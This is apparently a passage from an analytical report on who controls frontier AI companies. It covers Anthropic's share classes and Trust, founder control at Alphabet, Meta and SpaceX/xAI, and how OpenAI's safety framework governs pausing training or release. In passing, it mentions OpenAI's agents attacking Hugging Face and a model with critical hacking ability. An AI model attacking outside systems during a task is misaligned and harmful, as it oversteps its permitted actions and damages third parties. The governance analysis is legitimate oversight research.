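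Anthropic offered 980 million shares at $83 each, worth about $81 billion in total, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Prices Class A Common Stock IPO at 83 Dollars Per Share* (2026). Trading began on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026.

The founders' shrinking stake may be one reason for the change. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists the seven co-founders' holdings, totaling about 1.7 billion shares, including some options and unvested stock. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that an earlier price range of $70 to $78 a share valued the company at $1.26 trillion to $1.41 trillion, which implies about 18 billion shares in all. The founders therefore held roughly 9% of the company together, down from about 13% in February.

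Before the listing, one way to override the Trust under the certificate of incorporation was a combined vote of 85%, which any group with more than 15% could block. With 9% of the shares, the founders would probably have held less than that even excluding non-voting shares, so investors could have overridden the trustees without them. A founder voting share can prevent this, but it also makes the founders the shareholders the trustees have most reason to fear.

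### The five classes of shares

Anthropic has five classes of common stock. Three of them carry votes of some kind but no claim on the company's profits or assets.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share; 49.9% of general shareholder votes in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
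| F | Founder LLC, which holds a single share | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of directors outside the Trust's seats | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board, and generally has no other vote | No |

Anthropic's Class N shares generally turn into Class A shares when the holder transfers them to an unrelated buyer. If Google sold its stake on the market, the buyers would gain votes that Google never had. Those votes would come out of the same 49.9%, so each existing Class A share would count for slightly less, and the founders would lose no voting power.

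Class E is the least familiar of the five share classes. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, says employees receive these shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity, and that the class expires when the founder share does. Voting power among staff therefore depends on how much stock employees have been granted and how much of it they have pledged, so a long-serving employee who has pledged a large holding could outvote dozens of recent recruits.

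Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reports that Anthropic warns Class A buyers they cannot change the outcome of a shareholder vote or director election "regardless of how they vote". UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* adds that the founders' voting power doesn't depend on their economic stake and that new shares can't dilute it. The founders can sell or give away most of their Class A stock and keep their majority. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. If they had already donated that share, they would own about 2% of the company and still cast 50.1% of the votes.

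### How Founder LLC decides

Founder LLC's only known function is to hold the Class F share. Its members are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Benjamin Mann is not a member, although he has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is, according to the prospectus, "often referred to as a co-founder."

Each continuing founder has one vote, and a majority decides how to cast the Class F share. Four people who together own a little over 5% of the company can therefore decide any general shareholder vote. The chief executive needs the support of three other founders. If his sister votes with him, he needs two more, and an opponent would need four of the other five to defeat them.

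If the founders cannot agree, the share votes in proportion to everyone else's votes. Suppose 60% of the other votes favour a proposal. The Class F share then adds 60% of its own 50.1 points, and the total in favour is:

49.9 × 0.6 + 50.1 × 0.6 = 60%

If the founders deadlock, the other shareholders decide the outcome, which gives public investors control they otherwise lack. A commentator in Legal 500 writes that he would not have thought of using the public as the tie-breaker.

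With seven members, the group can't tie on a yes-or-no question unless somebody abstains. But if one founder left and wasn't replaced, three of the remaining six could deadlock the group and leave the decision to the other shareholders. Large investors would then have a reason to court individual founders, and the founders would have a reason to settle disputes before voting.

A founder who leaves loses their vote, but the share keeps its full weight for those who remain. The share has no fixed expiry date and ends only after enough founders have left. Mowshowitz's reading is that the Trust will then run Anthropic. He expects this to happen well after the company thinks AI will have transformed the world. If so, the founders will hold the share through the years when decisions about AI matter most.

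KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic will have a staggered board after the founder share ends. Directors on such a board are usually split into three groups, and shareholders elect one group a year. An outsider who bought most of the votes could replace only about a third of the elected directors at the first annual meeting, and Delaware law normally requires cause to remove the rest early. As long as the Trust still chose a majority, the buyer could not take over the board. Staggered terms would matter more if the Trust had also lost its seats, because the buyer would then need at least two annual meetings to win control, giving the directors time to negotiate or look for another buyer.

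### The seventh board seat

According to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), the Trust can appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, while the founders' votes decide the other three. Mowshowitz agrees that the Trust chooses a majority but calls one of its seats "trickier" than the rest. By one unconfirmed account, the Trust fills three seats freely but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to nominate the seventh director.

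The difference could decide who controls the board. The nominating committee will not consist entirely of independent directors, and KSL reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and chair, sits on it. If the committee could refuse the Trust's candidate and the seat stayed empty, the board would have three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by the founders. A motion fails on a tied vote, so neither group could remove the chief executive or change existing policy on its own.

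Earlier in 2026, Fried and Reiter listed Daniela Amodei among the four directors the Trust had elected. If she still holds a Trust seat, she and the three directors chosen by the founders make up a majority of the board. The trustees could replace her at any time, so this would be their choice and not a flaw in the rules. Until they did, however, the founders could have both a majority of shareholder votes and a sympathetic majority on the board.

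Anthropic can have a partly independent nominating committee because it is a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules. Sources explain this status differently. UA.News, relaying a report by CNBC, attributes it to the Trust's right to elect most of the board, while Legal 500 points out that Anthropic issued the founder share just before the offering so that the exemptions for controlled companies would apply from the first day. If the Trust's right alone is enough, Anthropic can keep the exemptions after the founders leave. It uses them sparingly for now, as most of its directors and all members of its audit and compensation committees are independent.

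### Which coalition can do what

The table below shows who would have to cooperate to make five important decisions. For a sale or a change to the company's purpose, it uses Delaware's default rules, which require approval from the board and from holders of a majority of the votes. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation may require more. Stokel-Walker writes that any change to the structure needs substantial agreement from several parties.

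| Decision | Who can make it | Who can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Elect a majority of directors | The Trust, if it fills four seats freely | Possibly the nominating committee, for one seat |
| Remove the chief executive | Four of the seven directors | No shareholder vote can; founders and staff could threaten to leave |
| Change the Trust's powers | Reportedly the founders and employees together | Probably either group, by refusing; perhaps the Trust's directors |
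| Sell the company | A board majority and the founders | The Trust's directors or the founders |
| Amend the public purpose | A board majority and the founders | The Trust's directors or the founders |

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the Trust can still dismiss Dario Amodei only through the directors it elects. The founders' 50.1% does not directly protect them, because holders of one share class cannot remove another class's directors without cause. Before the listing, an unpublished agreement with investors required more than a simple majority of the board for some decisions. Such agreements usually end when a company goes public, but if this one survived and covers dismissing the chief executive, four directors would not be enough to remove him.

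The directors chosen by the Trust can block a sale of the company in a board vote, and the founders can block it in a shareholder vote. A hostile bidder could try to bypass the board by offering to buy stock directly from shareholders, but buying every Class A share would give it only 49.9% of the general votes. Changing the public purpose in the certificate of incorporation requires approval in the same two votes. Public investors cannot force or block a sale or a change of purpose unless the founders are deadlocked.

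These safeguards depend on the Trust's directors doing what the trustees want. A director the Trust elected might sincerely think a sale served the mission, and once the sale had closed, replacing that director would be too late to stop it. Before the listing, the rules entitled the Trust to five days' notice of some major transactions. The Trust could replace a director in that time, but it could hardly study a merger worth more than a trillion dollars.

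### Can founders and employees overrule the Trust?

Mowshowitz claims that the founders can overrule the Trust if employees join them. If he is right, the Trust is independent of investors but not of the founders and employees acting together.

The design of Class E fits his claim. It gives employees votes but no money, limits those votes to a few matters, and ends when the founder share does. Anthropic would have little reason to create such a class unless it needed the staff's consent for something important, and changing the Trust is the obvious candidate. If the votes were meant only to give staff a voice, there would be no clear reason to end them when the founders leave.

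None of this proves the claim. NDTV Profit and Financial Express both report that Class E votes on limited matters, but neither identifies them. The employees' votes might be an additional safeguard, for instance if staff had to approve a change that investors and founders already wanted. "Overrule" could mean reversing one decision or permanently changing the Trust's powers, which would be far more serious. We can say only that the claim is credible and that the structure makes most sense if it is true.

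Delaware law gives the Trust some protection, because a class of shares votes separately on any amendment to the certificate that would harm its special rights. The trustees could therefore refuse to give up the Class T share's power to elect directors. But anyone with the right to amend the separate trust agreement could replace the trustees without changing the share. A vote by founders and employees could take the place of the earlier shareholder override.

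Together, the staff and founders would be powerful even without the formal right. The staff can threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, and the founders manage the company and already have half the votes. In a formal vote, the founders would at least have to state what they wanted to change and persuade enough colleagues with Class E shares. Those colleagues have promised much of their stock to charity, so they would personally gain less from a higher share price, although their chosen charities would still gain.

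The Trust's position is therefore strongest when founders and staff disagree. If the founders wanted to release a model that many employees thought dangerous, the trustees could block it with little risk of being overruled. If everyone inside the company wanted to release it and only the trustees objected, they would risk being overruled, as the OpenAI directors were after they dismissed Altman.

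### The case for founder control

Anthropic argues that its seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It tells investors that its decisions may conflict with their short-, medium- or long-term financial interests. Shareholders who disliked such a decision could normally replace directors or accept a takeover bid. With 50.1% of the votes, the founders can keep a costly safety policy in place through several quarters of poor financial results.

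The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts this arrangement with the listing of SpaceX, which concentrated power in Elon Musk alone. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and were still together five years after starting their company. That record suggests they can share power without a destructive quarrel, but it doesn't show how they would vote if their chief executive were wrong about something important.

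The timing of the founder share also favours Anthropic. Legal 500 compares Anthropic with the internet company Cloudflare, whose founders face a lawsuit in Delaware after trying to strengthen their control seven years after going public. Anthropic created its founder share before the first public sale, so everyone who bought Class A stock could read the terms and pay less for weaker votes. This argument doesn't cover people who own no shares. They bear many of the risks the Trust was meant to address, but had no part in agreeing the terms.

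Founders with a majority of the votes can also easily resist shareholders who control more than a trillion dollars' worth of stock, which trustees with no stake or role in the company may find hard to do. As long as the founders agree with the trustees about safety, the founder share and the Trust together are a much stronger check on shareholders than the Trust was alone.

### Doubts about seven founders

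Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was one of the most interesting governance experiments he had seen. But he called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' role in selecting the first trustees could either preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Only one of those trustees remains, and the trustees now choose their own successors, so that doubt has weakened.

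Frazier also found no rule in the prospectus requiring executives to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. The founders and trustees might therefore learn of a disputed release only after managers had decided on it.

NDTV's opinion piece *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard* is more critical, arguing that the founders will probably follow their leader because they share a strong belief in the dangers of AI and in Anthropic's special role in averting them. Former employees told its author that the company's prevailing view of existential risk was hard to contradict. These anonymous recollections concern staff, not the founders' private discussions, but they bear on a real weakness of group decisions, which is that shared beliefs can be hard to challenge.

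Seven people voting catch more mistakes than one person only if they judge independently. Suppose each founder has a 60% chance of recognising a bad decision. If their judgments are independent, the chance that at least four recognise it is about 71%. If they all think alike, it stays at 60%. The founders are close colleagues who have worked together for years, and two are siblings, so their judgments are probably closer to identical than to independent.

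The founders also have a large financial stake, worth about $20 billion each at the offering price. Each planned to sell about $260 million of stock in the offering, little more than 1% of that stake. Giving 80% to charity would still leave each with about $4 billion. If a delayed release led to a 10% fall in the share price, each founder would lose around $2 billion on paper, and the charities would share the loss.

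The business plan could make restraint even harder. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic intends to use AI to improve its own AI, and will lose to its rivals if it fails. In the earlier condition, this raises *G*, the gain from breaking a promise to wait. He also thinks the company plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Some of that may be ordinary caution in a document written for investors, since fewer people would buy shares in a company that advertised its readiness to give up revenue.

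Mowshowitz also considers the Trust a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety. The prospectus lists AI safety among the trustees' expected areas of expertise, yet none of the four serving in 2026 is an AI researcher. When the founder share ends and the Trust becomes the dominant party, its members may be less able to judge a model than the people they replace.

### What investors and suppliers can still do

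The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would become the most valuable public benefit corporation. Public shareholders can sell their stock, and a falling price hurts founders and staff who hold it. Shareholders can also sue over the directors' balancing duty. At a value of about $1.5 trillion, the listing cut the minimum holding for such a suit from about $30 billion of stock to $2 million, or about 24,000 shares at $83 each. The directors can still easily meet the legal standard for that duty.

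The founder share probably makes the founders controlling stockholders, so shareholders can also challenge deals between the founders and Anthropic in court. This restrains self-dealing but does little to stop the founders from risking the public's safety when no private deal is involved.

Anthropic has less need than most young companies to please new investors. It held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, and its own part of the offering raised about $79 billion before costs. But it has also committed to buying computing power. *The Wall Street Journal*, as Mowshowitz quotes it, puts these commitments at $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft, all payable "regardless of actual usage". Google and Amazon have no ordinary votes on their Class N shares, but the founders can ignore a shareholder's objection much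 more easily than a payment due to a supplier, and a long pause in selling new models would make these payments harder to meet.

About a week after trading began, the NDTV column said it remained to be seen how far the Trust would constrain the founders. The first annual meeting as a listed company won't settle this, because the founders' votes will decide the contested seats however other shareholders vote. A clearer test would come if the Trust refused to reappoint a director the founders wanted to keep, or if its directors held back a model the founders wanted to release.

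## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI under founder control

The founders of Alphabet (the parent of Google and Google DeepMind), Meta and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) can elect every director of their companies. Anthropic's founders hold most of the ordinary votes but share control with a trust, which the other three companies don't have. The AI laboratories at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX are also parts of larger businesses.

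Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, its Class B shares ten and its Class C shares none. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of Class B and together have slightly more than half of the votes. They leave daily management to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, but they could replace the board that employs him.

### DeepMind's attempts at independence

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to develop AGI, and Google bought it in January 2014. Facebook had also tried to buy it, so the founders had the leverage to ask Google to keep their technology out of military use and to set up an ethics board. According to The Economist's magazine 1843, the two sides signed an agreement that would give this board control of any AGI DeepMind created.

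The main provision of the promise would take effect only once AGI existed. Google never announced who sat on the board. The board reportedly met only once, in 2015 at SpaceX, with Musk as host. By the end of that year, Musk had helped found OpenAI as a competitor.

DeepMind's leaders then spent several years negotiating with Google over a separate legal structure with independent directors. In April 2021, Hassabis told staff that Google had ended the talks. The Wall Street Journal revealed the talks the next month, reporting that the founders had considered a legal form that nonprofits use because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. DeepMind remained a Google subsidiary, and a council of senior Google executives continued to review sensitive work.

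The strongest threat DeepMind's leaders could make was to resign and take researchers with them. Google could not have hidden its refusal, so *d* was 1 in the earlier condition for a self-enforcing agreement. But *L*, the loss Google would suffer, was limited because Google would have kept DeepMind's code and models, and it had a second laboratory, Google Brain, whose researchers had helped invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

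The chance of a joint departure, *c*, was probably also low. OpenAI's staff had an offer from Microsoft within three days of Altman's dismissal in 2023, while DeepMind's researchers had no such public offer. The researchers also depended on Google's money. Nearly all of DeepMind's revenue came from other Alphabet companies, and its 2019 accounts show that Google wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt.

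Outside income would have made DeepMind less dependent on Google. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a summary of an interview with Hassabis's biographer, describes a hedge fund that Hassabis secretly built inside DeepMind to beat the investor Jim Simons. Whatever its purpose, the fund did not free DeepMind from Google's budget. Mallaby spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, so his book is probably a better guide to Hassabis's intentions than to Google's.

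Delay also favoured Google, because DeepMind's researchers kept working for it while the talks continued. Suleyman left DeepMind in 2019 and Google in 2022, but staff did not leave en masse with him, and DeepMind's legal position stayed the same. The founders' best chance to get an enforceable structure had been before the sale, when Google still needed their consent.

In April 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain and put Hassabis in charge. He gained many more researchers and more influence over Google's products. But those products now depended on the merged laboratory's models, which made a separation much less likely. In February 2025, Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons, and Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. By then, he had stopped publicly defending the limit on military work he had sought in 2014.

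Page and Brin still face some limits. Shareholders sued when Google planned to issue non-voting Class C shares, which would preserve the founders' control. A settlement let the plan go ahead in 2014 but required Google to compensate Class C holders if their shares traded too far below the voting ones. Google later paid them more than $500 million. Competition has influenced the AI laboratory more than these limits have. ChatGPT's success led Google to reorganise its AI research within months, after DeepMind's leaders had failed for years to get the changes they wanted.

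### Zuckerberg's votes and Meta's new shares

Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through Class B shares with ten votes each. He has about 61% of the votes, according to Mint's *Meta suspends plan to issue new shares to Mark Zuckerberg*. If everyone else held one-vote shares, he would own about 13.5% of the stock, by the voting formula given earlier.

Other Meta shareholders can't outvote Zuckerberg. At the annual meeting in May 2026, Meta (2026) counted about 1.76 billion Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares, present or represented by proxy. Class B made up 16% of those shares but had 66% of the votes, so a proposal backed by every Class A share and no Class B share would have received 34%. Through a shareholder resolution in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, investors ask the board to phase out Class B's extra votes, for example within seven years. The resolution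 can embarrass the board, but it can't pass without Zuckerberg's support.

Zuckerberg can sell only a limited amount of stock without losing control of Meta. Because his shares carry ten votes each, he needs slightly more than 9% of the company for a majority of the votes, so he could sell about a third of his stake before losing that majority. In October 2026 Meta's board approved a plan to loosen this limit. Shareholders would receive one new Class C share for each share they own, with the same economic rights but almost no votes. Zuckerberg could then sell all his Class C shares and keep 61% of the votes with less than 7% of the company.

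Fakti.bg's *Meta Blocks Zuckerberg's Billion-Dollar Scheme*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says Zuckerberg could sell 20% of his new shares immediately. The plaintiffs estimate in their lawsuits that these would be worth nearly $24 billion.

Meta says it needs the new class of shares to pay for AI. Its internal forecasts suggest it may have to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years. CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit* adds that the shares would help Meta make acquisitions and keep its best staff, and that a planned $60 billion share sale depends on them.

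The financing argument is weaker than it looks. If a fifth of Zuckerberg's new shares is worth $24 billion, his whole stake is worth about $240 billion and Meta about $1.8 trillion. At that price, selling $60 billion of Class A shares would reduce his votes only from about 61% to 60%. Meta could raise more than $800 billion this way before he lost his majority, provided he sold nothing and the price held. A lower share price or large stock awards to staff would reduce that sum. For now, the plan seems to matter more for Zuckerberg's own sales than for Meta's ability to raise money.

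Investors sued within days of the board's approval. *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg* (Rutz, 2026) describes a proposed class action by union pension funds and others against Zuckerberg and Meta's directors in Delaware's Court of Chancery. Shareholders have filed ten suits in all, and the lead plaintiffs include CalSTRS, the pension fund for California's teachers, and the Danish pension company PFA. The plaintiffs say the directors gave in to pressure from Zuckerberg.

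*Meta-Aktie* (2026), a German market report, says that Meta's board itself disclosed Zuckerberg's threat to leave California if he didn't get the plan. California was considering a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth, which voters rejected in early November. The plaintiffs also object that Meta did not obtain a fairness opinion (an outside adviser's assessment of the terms) or the approval of most independent shareholders. Because disinterested directors can approve such a deal without a shareholder vote, the case will probably depend on how independent Meta's directors were.

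*Meta Share Plan Fight Gets January Injunction Hearing* (Rutz, 2026) reports that on 4 November the court agreed to an early January hearing on the investors' request for an injunction and rejected Meta's proposal for a full trial before the plan took effect. Two weeks later Meta promised not to issue the shares during the proceedings. The trial is due to run from 19 to 23 April 2027. The amendment creating the Class C shares could still take effect on 19 January, but Zuckerberg would have none to sell.

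A similar investor suit has worked before. In 2016 Facebook, as Meta was then called, proposed issuing non-voting shares so that Zuckerberg could give away most of his stock without losing control. Investors sued, alleging that the board committee "did not bargain hard" with him, according to Fortune (2016). The company dropped the plan in 2017, shortly before he was due to testify.

Meta's directors and officers also settled a suit over their oversight of the company during the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, after the trial began in July 2025. The settlement spared Zuckerberg from testifying, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026). A controlling founder who can win any shareholder vote can still be made to testify, which may be why both disputes ended when they did.

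The courts could become a weaker limit on Zuckerberg's control. Meta officials have said they are considering moving the company's incorporation out of Delaware, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Investors Settle Suit With Zuckerberg, Other Officials*. Other companies' departures had already led Delaware to overhaul its corporate law in 2025. If the board proposed a move, Zuckerberg's votes would normally be enough to approve it.

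### From xAI to SpaceX

Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, a form similar to a PBC. CNBC reported in 2025 that the company had dropped this status by May 2024. In August 2024, Musk filed his federal suit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its public mission. Benefit status had probably done little to restrain him, because mainly shareholders can enforce a benefit corporation's duties, but dropping it meant they no longer could.

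xAI acquired X, the social network formerly called Twitter, in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired the combined company in February 2026. Musk controlled the businesses on both sides of each deal, so SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) treats the mergers as transactions between companies "under common control".

xAI's other founders could not hold him to the original arrangement. By mid-February 2026, at least half of the 12 founders had left, including Igor Babuschkin, who went on to start an investment firm with an interest in AI safety. They left over about two years and for different reasons, so Musk never faced a joint demand of the kind that OpenAI's staff made in 2023. Repeated departures can slow a laboratory down, but he could hire replacements and kept the computers.

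SpaceX went public in June 2026. Each Class A share carries one vote and each Class B share carries ten. SpaceX expected Musk to hold about 82% of the votes after the listing. Fund overseers put his share of the equity at 42% in a letter reported by Fortune (2026).

Musk's control rests on the right to elect directors as well as on the extra votes. Class B holders, voting separately, elect 51% of the board, rounded up, or five directors on a board of nine. They keep this right as long as a single Class B share exists. Because Class B shares generally become Class A when their holder transfers them, Musk could sell most of his stock and still choose the majority of directors, provided he kept more than half of the remaining Class B votes. If he sold too many, another Class B holder could take control.

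Only a vote of SpaceX's Class B shareholders can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, so the company's directors lack the formal power that OpenAI's directors used to dismiss Altman. The fund overseers pointed out that Musk would have to vote against himself to be removed. Meta's board can in principle dismiss Zuckerberg, though he could then replace the directors.

SpaceX has also made shareholder lawsuits much harder to bring. It is incorporated in Texas, where a 2025 law lets listed companies set a minimum stake of up to 3% of the stock for bringing a derivative suit. SpaceX adopted the full 3%, which it valued at about $53 billion. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* notes that derivative suits are the claims a controlled company is most likely to face. A federal court has upheld a similar threshold at another Texas company.

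A shareholder with enough stock to sue must still prove that a director or officer breached a duty through fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law. SpaceX's bylaws send most disputes to the Texas Business Court and, as far as the law allows, rule out class actions and juries. SpaceX concedes that courts may refuse to enforce some of these terms.

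Shareholders who make proposals, other than nominations and procedural matters, also need 3% of the voting shares and must solicit holders of at least 67% of the voting power. All other shareholders together have less than 18% of the voting power, so anyone who wanted to limit Musk's control would have to ask for his support.

| Company | Founders' votes | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Minimum stake for a derivative suit |
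|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Slightly over half, held by Page and Brin | The board, which they can replace | One share |
| Meta | About 61%, held by Zuckerberg | The board, which he can replace | One share |
| SpaceX | About 82%, held by Musk | Class B holders, in practice Musk | 3% of the stock, about $53 billion |

Truth on the Market's *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance* (2026) argues that SpaceX's structure is not only a problem of shareholder protection. The argument holds for AI safety, because xAI's models might also harm people who own no shares.

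Musk's customers have more influence than his shareholders. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports that Anthropic, a competitor of xAI, pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. That is $15 billion a year, equal to about 80% of SpaceX's total revenue in 2025. The US government accounts for about a fifth of SpaceX's business, according to Semafor. Either customer could do Musk more financial harm than a shareholder revolt could, but neither is known to have used this leverage to influence xAI's models.

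### The case for undivided control

A company that one person controls can reorganise, spend or stop without negotiating between rival centres of power. The merger of DeepMind and Google Brain is the best example among these companies. According to TBPN Digest's summary of Mallaby's account, Hassabis brought in "strike teams", a method from video-game development, and moved researchers onto shared code with defined goals. Within two and a half years, Google's Gemini models outranked OpenAI's on benchmarks. Alphabet's money, chips and data centres must also have contributed, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from unified leadership.

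Meta's management argues that the share structure supports a long-term focus, while a lead independent director and independent committees provide oversight, according to Boardroom Alpha's summary. A founder who can't lose a vote can spend heavily on research that may not earn a return for years. He can also hold back a dangerous model despite investors' complaints, as Anthropic's founders say they might.

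Undivided control also makes it clear who is responsible. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, outsiders could not tell whether managers, the board or the safety committee had failed. If xAI released a model that caused similar harm, Musk could hardly claim that a board had kept him from stopping it. A company with one undisputed leader is also unlikely to have three chief executives in three days, as OpenAI did in November 2023.

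But most of these advantages come from having one person in charge, even if that person can be removed. Hassabis has wide authority over Google's AI research, and Pichai can still dismiss him. A board could give a chief executive the same freedom to act quickly, stepping in only after a serious failure. The argument for permanent control must depend on the claim that investors or directors would remove a good leader for the wrong reasons. That can happen, but permanent control also protects a leader they would be right to remove.

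Clear responsibility also does little good unless someone can impose consequences. Everyone knows that Elon Musk runs SpaceX, but its shareholders can't dismiss him and can seldom sue him. In the earlier condition, *d* may be close to 1 while *c* and *L* are close to zero.

Independent review can prevent some mistakes. Suppose a founder makes ten major decisions and each has a 10% chance of being a serious error. The chance of at least one error is about 65%. If a reviewer who could veto decisions caught half of the errors, that chance would fall to about 40%. The reviewer would also cause delays and block some good decisions, so the case for review is strongest where an error would be hard to reverse, as with the release of model weights.

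A founder's financial stake is only a partial substitute for such review. Musk would bear a large part of any fall in SpaceX's value, while Zuckerberg could bear less than 7% of a loss at Meta if the company issued the new shares and he sold all of his. Neither stake gives its owner a direct financial reason to prevent harm to people outside the company unless that harm would also hurt the business.

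A founder with sole control on paper may not actually make the decisions. SpaceX warns investors that Musk "does not devote his full time and attention" to its businesses, since he also runs Tesla and has other ventures. Like the overloaded board in Aghion and Tirole's model, he may leave many decisions about xAI's models to managers whom outsiders can't name. Only he has the power to correct those decisions.

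## Who can stop a model's training or release

Managers make most decisions about whether to release a particular model. Shareholders don't vote on them, and directors often don't either, though a founder with most of the shareholder votes can replace the directors. Several companies describe how they make these decisions in safety frameworks, their published policies for finding and containing catastrophic risks.

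### From test results to a decision

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff test each new frontier model before release and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability and, if so, whether the planned safeguards are sufficient. It then advises the chief executive, or someone the chief executive has designated, who makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk.

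The advisory group has little independence. The chief executive or the designee appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and can decide without it. The board can reverse a decision, and under the restructuring agreements the SSC can halt a release.

Anthropic's Risk Reports need approval from both the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, but the officer's approval is a check on the chief executive only if the officer is willing to withhold it.

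It is less clear who has the last word at Google DeepMind.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assesses the risk | Staff, then the Safety Advisory Group | The company, in its Risk Reports | Senior Google executives reviewed sensitive work in 2021; current steps unclear |
| Recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Unclear | Unclear |
| Decides | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report; some reports also need the board and the Trust | Unclear |
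| Must be told | The SSC sees the process and can demand reports | The board and the Trust receive the reports | Unclear |
| Can overrule | The board; the SSC on safety and security | The board | Pichai and Alphabet's board, through their authority over the business |
| Is the decider also responsible for the product's success? | **Yes** | **Yes**, for the chief executive | **Probably**, if a Google executive decides |

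In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found that most companies used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and left unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in detail. Three others, not including OpenAI or Google DeepMind, mentioned a similar role. The median score for risk governance was 20%, while a company that copied the best practice of each of its peers would have scored 75%. These scores measure what companies had written down by late 2025, so their actual behavior may be better or worse.

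OpenAI's framework contains something close to an automatic stop. If a model reaches the "High" level of dangerous capability, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also needs sufficient safeguards during development, and must halt development until it has specified which safeguards would be sufficient. But management decides whether a model is Critical and writes the standard that ends the halt. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar ones. To do so, it must announce the change, judge that the overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and remain more protective than the rival.

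An outside authority can enforce a narrower set of rules. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European law. It bars OpenAI from deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but OpenAI assesses what is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of the company's own framework. OpenAI took in $1 million about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The policy also mainly covers models that OpenAI has released, so it gives the state little say over training.

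### OpenAI's pauses in training

The Hugging Face attack and a more capable model, Astra, tested these rules in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra. It paused the work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

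On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run remained on hold until 28 August.

In its account, OpenAI does not say who ordered the pause, and mentions neither the board nor the SSC. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, explaining the pause, but this doesn't establish that either of them made the decision. Under the framework, Altman or his designee had the final say. Nothing public indicates that anyone outside management had to agree.

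Management can stop its own project without permission. The SSC's approval right matters more when management wants to restart, and it is not publicly known whether the committee approved the restart on 28 August.

It is also unclear which rule required the pause. In early August OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical, so it could treat the halt rule as not yet binding. On 3 September it released Astra as its first Critical model, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), and planned to limit the most advanced hacking features to a group of testers at first. OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached this level, but had not done so. Not For Private Gain objects that the company was improvising safeguards instead of applying a standard written in advance. OpenAI could reply that its August security requirements were that standard. The framework does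 not settle the argument, because it doesn't require anyone outside the company to approve the standard.

OpenAI reports that the pause brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

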